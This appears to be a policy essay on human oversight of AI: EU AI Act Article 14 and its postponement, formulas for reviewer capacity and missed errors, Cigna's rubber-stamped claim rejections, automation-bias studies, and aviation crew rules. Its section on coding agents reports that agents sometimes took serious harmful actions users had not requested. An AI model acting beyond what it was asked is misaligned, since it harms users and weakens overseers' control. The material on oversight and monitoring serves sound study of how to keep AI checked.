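Article 14 applies directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, but not Section B. Section A lists laws on lifts, toys, medical devices and similar products. Section B lists laws for sectors with their own approval systems, including civil aviation and cars. AI in a Section B product can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not bind it directly. For example, an AI system that flies an airliner could be classed as high-risk even though its maker has no duties under Article 14. The EU is supposed to add matching requirements to each sector's own law "in due course", in the Omnibus's words.

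The Act already required the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing certain aviation rules. The Omnibus makes a small change, described as a technical correction, that extends this obligation to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. The obligation is weak because the Commission can consider Article 14, conclude that aviation's existing rules on crews and certification are sufficient, and make no changes.

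Machinery changed more, moving from Section A to Section B. Article 14 would have applied directly to a factory robot with an AI safety component, but now it will not. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for such AI to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This instruction is firmer than the one for aviation, because the new rules must reflect the Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection.

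The original plan did not include the move. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a Commission proposal to amend the AI Act and the aviation regulation. The machinery regulation appears only in the text that Parliament and the Council agreed. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed that agreement past its expected date in April. The explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection for machinery as "relocated" and not dropped. That description is fair if the Commission delivers on time, but the Commission was late with the classification guidelines.

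Article 14 may apply less fully even to products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and may not reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can block its proposals. Depending on what the Commission decides, Article 14 could stop applying in full to a medical device even though the article's text is unchanged since 2024.

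### The new dates and the systems they exempt

The Omnibus postponed the duties for both routes, by sixteen months for listed uses and by a year for products.

| High-risk AI systems | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

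Article 111 sets no deadline for high-risk systems in private hands that were on the market or in use before the duties began. The duties apply to these systems only once their design changes significantly.

The exemption applies to a type and model, not to each individual machine. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of an AI controller for water pumps in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units in 2035 without meeting Article 14. A service whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months might lose the exemption quickly if a new model counts as a significant change of design, but the Omnibus does not settle that point. Industrial equipment that runs unchanged for many years could stay exempt for its whole life. Article 111 gives operators a reason not to update an old system, even when the update would make it safer.

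In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards and the national authorities and assessment bodies meant to apply them. Keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. Industry had made the same argument. IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's delay in issuing the guidelines helped the Omnibus pass faster.

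This argument has some force for human oversight. The draft standard on oversight came out for public comment only in August 2026, the month the first duties were due to start, so a provider would have had to guess what a regulator would accept as "effective".

However, following a standard is one way to show compliance, and the duty never required it. A provider could have built in a stop function, explained the system's limits and tested whether overseers notice errors without waiting for standards. Meanwhile, companies have been rapidly handing work to AI agents, and for another sixteen months they can do so in the listed uses without any duty under Article 14.

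The stronger objection is that the delay also enlarged the group of systems that may never have to comply, because the Omnibus moved the cut-off in Article 111 from 2 August 2026 to the new start dates. The EU could have given providers more time and kept the old cut-off, or set a date by which every older system must comply, as it does for public authorities. Missing standards explain why a provider needed until December 2027, but not why a system it sells before then should still be exempt in 2035.

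### Three systems at a grid company

Suppose a company running a high-voltage grid puts three new AI systems into service in 2028. Its government has designated it a critical entity, and nobody sold these models before December 2027, so the exemption for older systems in Article 111 does not apply. One system forecasts demand, one disconnects faulty lines, and one is an agent that reschedules power plants. All three serve the supply of electricity, so each system's classification depends on whether it is a safety component.

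**The load forecaster** is probably not high-risk. The European Commission lists demand forecasting as an example of an out-of-scope system, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes software that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand at intervals such as 15 minutes, but its reasoning there is less convincing. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead operators and traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, yet it finds no "direct link" to harm.

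That example dates from May. In July, the Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 6 that makes any system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The paragraph does not mention a direct link, so a regulator could use it to argue that an influential forecasting system belongs in the class. The company would reply that a bad forecast endangers nobody as long as operators keep reserves and protection systems work.

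**The protection system** detects a fault and opens circuit breakers before the fault damages equipment or spreads. Its only purpose is to prevent physical harm, so if it is an AI system, it is high-risk and Article 14 applies. Many protection devices are not AI systems, because the Act covers systems that infer from their inputs what output to produce. A relay that trips when the current passes a threshold set by an engineer follows a fixed rule. The company could therefore keep its protection system outside the Act by using only devices that follow fixed rules.

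If the device does use AI here, it is the system that Article 14 most clearly covers, but nobody can approve or veto a disconnection that takes a fraction of a second. Oversight therefore has to be what Baum and Laux call anticipatory, in which engineers set the limits beforehand, study the records and switch the device to a conventional backup if it works incorrectly. Article 14 permits this because it requires measures that suit the context.

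**The rescheduling agent** is the most important of the three for delegation and the hardest to classify. It changes how much each plant generates, either to cut costs or to keep power flows within what the lines can carry. A provider that sells it as a cost optimiser can cite the exclusion for optimisation and the recital, which describes a safety component as something the grid can function without.

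Two of the Commission's electricity examples are hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is in scope if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It is out of scope if it detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. The second example is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that human involvement does not affect a system's classification.

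The agent differs from both because it acts. The Commission excludes a system that warns of outages partly because it "does not act on itself" and leaves the response to the control centre. That reason does not apply to an agent that changes plant output without waiting for an operator. If the agent does so to prevent overloads, and a wrong instruction could black out a region with hospitals in it, the better reading is that it is high-risk under the failure test. If it only proposes the cheapest schedule, and separate software and an operator check that schedule before any output changes, it probably falls outside that test.

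If the agent is in the class, the forecaster may be too. A forecaster that feeds the agent's decisions is no longer clearly separable from them, so the company could not count on the exclusion for forecasting. If the company built the agent from a general-purpose product, Article 25 would probably make the company the agent's provider.

A company can lawfully avoid these requirements by having the agent send its schedule to an operator, who confirms it with a click, and by describing the agent in every document as a planning aid. Unless a regulator rejects that description, Article 14 would not apply, so the Act would not require the operator to understand the schedule or have time to check it.

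## Measuring whether reviewers can keep up and catch errors

If a grid operator has to confirm each schedule that an AI agent proposes, this limits delegation only to the extent that confirming takes time. The operator may also spend an hour on a schedule and still miss a serious mistake. Judging an approval rule in practice therefore requires measuring how many decisions reviewers can check and what share of the errors they catch.

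### How many decisions reviewers can check

The earlier formula for an approval rule assumed that reviewers check every decision. Many organisations check only a sample, which multiplies the number that the same staff can cover. If $R$ reviewers each work $H$ hours a day at $t$ minutes a check, and check a share $s$ of all decisions, the number of decisions the system can make each day is at most

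$$\frac{60RH}{ts}.$$

Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on checks, at three minutes a check, can complete 1,200 checks a day. This limits the AI system to 1,200 decisions a day if they check every decision, or 12,000 if they check one in ten.

A company that wants more volume will usually start by lowering $t$ or $s$, which costs nothing at first, because raising $R$ or $H$ means paying for more staff time. A rule that sets no minimum for either $t$ or $s$ does not cap volume, because the permitted volume grows without limit as either one approaches zero.

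The formula also uses daily averages, but decisions may arrive in bursts. If all 1,200 arrive within two hours, the ten reviewers can check only 400 of them in that time. An insurer can leave the other 800 until the afternoon, but a grid control room often can't wait that long.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Insurance laws in many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which is formally an approval rule. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, handled this requirement.

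A Cigna program called PXDX checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the program marked the claim for rejection, and a doctor signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took only 10 seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

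At that pace, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 rejections. At three minutes each, they would have spent 15,000 hours. PXDX is far simpler than modern AI, but the same arithmetic would apply to human review of any system.

Before PXDX, the approval rule limited how many claims Cigna rejected. Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before rejecting it could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to reject them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PXDX, said reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

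That limit disappeared once a rejection took a second. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. An ordinary review could cost more than that, so rejecting these claims would have made little financial sense if each one had needed a real review.

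This happened without any change in the law. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet that state's requirements. The wording arguably implied some minimum for $t$, but Cigna had been using the system for more than a decade before reporters obtained its internal records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

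### How often people let AI agents act alone

Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, supply the best current data on how people behave when a machine keeps asking for permission, though no law requires these approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users approve 97 percent of its coding agent's requests to take an action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

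An earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder covered, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. In the formula's terms, users choose to lower $s$ even when they bear the consequences of a mistake themselves.

Anthropic has since changed the default. From August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans start with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The agent asks the user for approval only when it cannot find a safe alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval each time.

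### How many errors get through

Suppose that a system makes $D$ decisions, that a share $e$ of them are wrong, and that reviewers catch a share $c$ of the errors in the decisions they check. The number of errors that get through is

$$De(1-sc).$$

Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the decisions they check. If they check every decision, 80 of the 200 errors get through. If they check one in ten, chosen at random, 188 get through.

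If each check takes three minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on checks, reviewing all 10,000 daily decisions takes 84 reviewers, and reviewing one in ten takes nine. Reviewing one in ten saves the employer 75 salaries but lets another 108 errors through each day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, and that harm often falls on people other than the employer.

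Employers can also rush reviewers. Suppose that cutting each check to 30 seconds lowers the share of errors caught from 60 to 15 percent. Reviewing every decision then takes 14 people and misses 170 errors, which is hardly better than having nine people carefully check a tenth of the decisions. A law that requires review of every decision without ensuring enough time for it may produce this result.

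Reviewers catch more errors when the sample is chosen to include likely errors than when it is random. If there are 200 errors and the tenth of outputs that reviewers check contains half of them, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see will catch 60, and 140 will get through. But such samples are usually chosen using the system's own uncertainty estimates, so the method fails when the system is wrong with high confidence, including in joint failures that nobody foresaw.

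### Experiments with wrong machine advice

Researchers have to measure $c$ in experiments, because nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work. The usual method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

In an early experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people who had a reliable but imperfect computer aid performed worse on a simulated flight task than people who had none. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them (errors of omission) and followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise (errors of commission).

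Doctors make both. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

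| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures probably overstate the problem in real screening, since 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez considers the study good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not of how often it does so at work.

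As evidence of errors of omission, Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that no cancer was there.

Bauer cites a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans, both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with the AI's help. That figure is a share of the remaining errors, so it doesn't show that the AI did harm overall. If an AI cut a group's errors from 100 to 40, and 18 of those 40 came from following bad advice, automation bias would account for 45 percent of the remaining errors.

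Language models raise a further difficulty because their advice is a fluent argument instead of a mark on an image. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

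In the largest recent test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and, once per session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

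Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which if anything should have made them more careful. If reviewers caught errors at this rate in the example of 10,000 decisions, they would miss 173 of the 200 errors even if they reviewed every decision.

Combining human review with the automated check would have helped little, because the testers rarely caught what the check missed. They refused only six commands that it had allowed, and requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

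Wilson and colleagues report a similar pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when the person was stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez cites, GPT-4 scored 92 percent when it diagnosed written cases alone, while doctors with access to it scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a better model would leave a human partner less to add. If people keep lowering the performance of stronger AI systems, the safety argument for human review will weaken as the systems improve.

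In a more encouraging result, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women found that breast screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method of two human readers, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit human review because the software points to one spot that the doctor can check at a glance, whereas a diagnosis written in confident prose takes about as much work to check as to produce. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, but it fits the evidence well. It implies that a reviewer can keep up with image-reading software much more easily than with an agent that writes plans.

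### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

Reviewers need skill to catch errors, so Bainbridge's worry that people lose skills they don't practice applies to them. It also applies to staffing rules, because people at the controls are of little use in a joint failure if they have forgotten how to do the job.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that highlights possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without the software, which were 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Sánchez, who also reviews this study, calls the result an early signal. The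 study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain part of the fall.

A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of examinations in the first phase and 30.0 percent in the last.

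The Norwegian trial included few doctors, and three of the seven inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the one in Poland, where the odds that a doctor would find an adenoma fell by 31 percent after adjustment for differences between patients. The Norwegian 95 percent confidence intervals exclude a fall of more than 24 percent for experienced doctors and 21 percent for inexperienced ones, though the trial counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

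Both results could plausibly be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. This offers little reassurance, because all of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves throughout. Neither study covers a job that a machine does alone for years while a person watches.

### The argument that mandates legitimise bad systems

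Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds two flaws in the 41 policies Green compiled. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence on automation bias suggests that they mostly cannot. Second, the policies as a result make faulty or controversial systems easier to defend. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the employee who reviews its output, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong.

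If Green is right, an oversight mandate can increase delegation. Suppose a welfare agency wants software to decide who loses benefits, but the public would not accept a fully automated system. A rule that an official must confirm each decision makes the system acceptable. If the official then confirms nearly all of them, taking a few seconds on each, the software is making decisions it would not have made without the rule.

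*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, both in the White House's recent policy framework and in state bills.

Green would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would also have a say before adoption. This requirement could limit delegation more strictly than a rule requiring human approval, because it could keep algorithms out of a whole category of decisions, but it would do little to slow a system that had met it.

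Green's first premise is somewhat too strong if it means that review achieves nothing. Very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 percent of the misleading cases correctly. In Michigan's unemployment system, described earlier, fraud accusations were wrong less than half as often when a person had reviewed them, though differences between the cases may explain some of that gap. The premise is more defensible as a claim about ordinary practice, where reviewers work fast and nobody measures what they miss.

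### The evidence for better design

The usual reply to Green is that most reviewers work under bad conditions and would be effective under better ones. Several remedies have some support, but they differ widely in how well they preserve a cap on delegation.

Green cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This counters automation bias because reviewers cannot simply adopt an answer they have not yet seen. But it may also make them too attached to their first judgement. The paper on the GPT-4 trial suggests that doctors may have clung to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, though the trial did not test this.

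An independent first judgement is the best of the remedies for limiting delegation. The reviewer has to do the whole task, so $t$ rises to the time the task takes without a machine, and the reviewer stays in practice. An employer that bought the system to save labour therefore has little reason to adopt this remedy voluntarily.

**Planting test errors** is a good way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, as the experiments above show. It is less clear whether it also makes reviewers more alert, because those experiments planted errors in secret and did not compare reviewers who expected them with reviewers who did not. Planting errors regularly might keep reviewers attentive when real mistakes are rare, but it might also teach them to recognise the planted ones.

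**Lighter workload.** The fall from 17 to 5 percent over a long session in Anthropic's test suggests that limiting the number of checks per session would help, although testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which twelve participants with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or concentrate on borderline grades.

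Asking reviewers for fewer, more consequential approvals may also help. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual actions. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than errors, but people do seem to read the plans. However, one approval then covers dozens of actions, which is a drawback if the approval requirement is meant to cap delegation.

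**Authority to refuse.** Sterz and others, whose work Faas and colleagues draw on, argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own actions, and are motivated to do the job properly. Cigna's doctors presumably had the formal power to approve a claim, but they also received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. The experiments described here did not vary the reviewer's authority, so the argument for it rests mostly on the common-sense view that reviewers who are penalised for refusing will refuse less often.

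Training and explanations are the cheapest remedies and have the weakest support. The 20-hour course did not prevent the 44 doctors from being misled. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. With explanations of the AI's reasoning, accuracy was 63.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act comes closest to these remedies, since it requires only that overseers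 be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Of the remedies, replacing the human reviewer with an automated one has the most impressive figures. Besides the 89 percent result, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The comparison is rough because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions. An automated check may well be safer for a software company, but it also delegates the review and does not limit the volume of delegated work.

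### Records an inspector should request

After ProPublica's report, a committee of the US Congress asked Cigna how many claims it had rejected through PXDX, how many each doctor had rejected, and how often patients had appealed and won, according to a ProPublica follow-up. These figures are a sensible core for any inspection, but an inspector who wants to know whether a mandate limits delegation should also collect the share of decisions reviewed, the time spent on each, how often reviewers override the system, and the results of tests with planted errors.

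**Review times** give $t$ directly, and together with staff hours they show whether the claimed volume is possible. The inspector should ask for the full distribution, since a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide thousands of instant ones. A long recorded time is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open during lunch, and a company that expects an inspection can make the software wait thirty seconds before it accepts a click. Short times are easier to interpret, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

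**Override rates** are easy to collect, but they don't show on their own whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers override 3 percent, or 300. Those overrides could include all 200 errors, or only about six if the reviewers picked cases at random. Green also objects to treating overrides as proof of good oversight, because people override correct advice too. The inspector therefore needs separate override rates for cases where the machine was right and cases where it was wrong, calculated from cases where somebody later established the answer.

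**Appeals and reversals** supply some of those answers, but the appealed cases are not a representative sample. The committee's chair said that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, part of the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 percent of the appealed refusals were overturned. So about 16 percent of all refusals were found to be wrong, about 4 percent were upheld on appeal, and nobody tested the other 80 percent. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 16 to 96 percent. For PXDX claims, Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, which would leave an even larger share of refusals untested.

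**Results on planted errors** come closest to measuring $c$, as long as the errors resemble real ones. A company can raise its score by planting obvious mistakes. A 2026 mammography study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, used a harder test. Without telling the six radiologists, the researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category, which was enough to matter but not enough to look absurd. But reviewers who see an error in about one case in three may be more alert, or more distrustful, than reviewers who see one in fifty.

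The test also needs enough planted errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 60 percent of ten planted errors, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, which makes the result too imprecise to be of much use. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 planted errors. A hospital department might need months to plant that many without distorting its normal work, so an inspector may have to pool results from several departments, which can hide a department that catches none of its planted errors.

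Sánchez also proposes testing how well clinicians perform without the AI, but notes that nobody has yet validated this as a safety indicator. The results may be the most useful record for a regulator concerned with joint failure, because they show what people could do if the AI stopped working. Staff can prepare for a scheduled test, so it will overstate their ability. An unannounced test is more accurate, but in a hospital or a control room it means withdrawing the software from people who may have come to need it, while patients or customers depend on their work.

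## Aviation: the two-pilot rule and the certification of automation

Airlines can safely test how their pilots perform without automation. Once or twice a year, pilots return to a simulator, where an instructor simulates an autopilot or engine failure and watches how they respond. The law also sets how many trained pilots must be on board, so aviation is the strongest test of whether a staffing rule limits delegation.

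### From five people to two

A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s usually had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radios let the pilots do the radio operator's job, and inertial navigation systems later replaced the navigator. By the early 1970s most large jets had a cockpit crew of three.

The flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems, lasted longer. US rules once required an engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload. After that, a manufacturer could remove the engineer by automating enough of the engineer's work.

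The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, fought two-person crews for years, and some airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three people although the FAA had certified it for two. In 1981, with the union threatening to strike, President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size. It concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and that safety did not justify a third. ALPA accepted the result, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

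Manufacturers now make much the same argument about the second pilot, but flying with one pilot would remove two protections that the 1981 decision left in place. Two pilots can check each other's work, and either can land the aircraft if the other collapses.

### What the rules require now

In the United States, the operating rule 14 CFR 121.385 requires scheduled airlines to fly with at least two pilots, or more if the aircraft's flight manual requires it. Manufacturers determine the minimum crew for a new aircraft under separate design rules, mainly 14 CFR 25.1523. That rule sets no fixed number but requires a crew large enough for safe operation, given each person's workload, how easily they can reach the controls, and the kind of flying involved.

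Even if a manufacturer proved that one pilot can fly a new airliner, American airlines would still have to carry two. The FAA could change this requirement by amending its own regulation after public consultation, without a vote in Congress.

Europe has the same pair of rules. The operating rule, ORO.FC.200, requires two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. According to *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the European design rule could in principle allow a single pilot on a large airliner if the EU dropped that requirement and the manufacturer showed that one person could manage every task in every phase of flight.

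The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets global aviation standards, require at least the crew specified in the flight manual, and they don't require two pilots on every airliner. For commercial flights at night or on instruments, they allow a single pilot only in propeller aircraft with at most nine passenger seats and a take-off mass of at most 5,700 kilograms.

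Smaller aircraft have looser rules because fewer people would die in a crash. US rules already let some charter flights with up to nine passenger seats use an approved autopilot instead of a second pilot.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

The cheapest way to comply with the two-pilot rule is to put two qualified people in the seats and let the automation fly.

Airlines already delegate most of the flying to automation. Crews usually engage the autopilot soon after take-off and disengage it shortly before landing. A crew that flies by hand for ten minutes of an eight-hour flight steers the aircraft for about 2 percent of the time. The law sometimes requires this delegation. At most cruising altitudes, regulators require an automatic system to hold the aircraft's height because the vertical gaps between aircraft are small. They also require an automatic landing system for landings in the thickest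 fog.

An airline could automate more of the pilots' remaining work, such as choosing a diversion airport or answering air traffic control, and still comply with the two-pilot rule, because the rule only sets the number of pilots.

The two-pilot rule does preserve a human fallback, which would be valuable if AI systems failed together. Every airliner in flight has two people on board who know how to land it. No other sector is required by law to keep trained people so close to the machine.

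However, how well pilots can take over from the automation depends on how much they practice flying by hand. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots do so more often, after flight data showed a rise in handling errors. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls stalled a flyable aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

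Pilots also need a working connection to the control surfaces. On most recent airliners, the pilot's stick inputs go through a computer, so a fault in that computer can affect the pilot's control as much as the autopilot's. Manufacturers add backup channels for this reason, but two pilots could do little about a failure that affected every channel.

### EASA's study of smaller crews

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the most thorough public study of whether one pilot could do the work of two. The study examined extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which one pilot flies the whole way and nobody else on board can take over.

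eMCO is attractive mainly for long flights, where airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns sleeping. If one pilot could legally be alone during the cruise, two might be enough. According to EASA's leaflet on the study, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, European manufacturers are confident that they could meet the safety objective and are developing their own safety cases.

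The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the €930,000 study. The researchers first described how a two-pilot crew handles a normal flight and a long list of abnormal events. They then went through the list again to see what would change with one pilot resting. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and receive a briefing.

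The events included wrong speed or altitude, storms, fire, engine failure, fuel leaks, loss of cabin pressure, medical emergencies and hijacking. In most of them, the lone pilot would do what two pilots do now, but with more work and nobody else to notice a mistake. One pilot in the A350 experiment chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned.

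#### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could match a human at detecting this. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, but a colleague can also notice odd inputs or a change in skin colour, and can ask the pilot a question.

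Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, as they sometimes do today. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come 7.5 minutes later on average, which is five times as long as a second pilot takes to notice. Cabin crew might also not notice that a pilot who was awake was confused, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

#### Waking the other pilot

Sleep inertia, the reduced ability to think clearly after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The resting pilot should therefore stay out of decisions when first woken, which leaves the other pilot alone for the worst part of an emergency. Most crews in the A350 experiment had trouble following that procedure and thought it unrealistic for a captain to wake up to a serious failure and take no part.

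Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.

In one result that favoured eMCO, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, a fire that starts while that pilot is asleep. The experiment also had few participants.

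#### Staying awake alone

In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots on average need a toilet break slightly more often than that.

Airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. European rules let one pilot take a planned nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, and pilots commonly leave briefly for the toilet. But eMCO would make flying alone routine and at least double its length, with the other pilot out of the cockpit.

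#### What the researchers concluded

In June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. The largest gaps concerned incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia.

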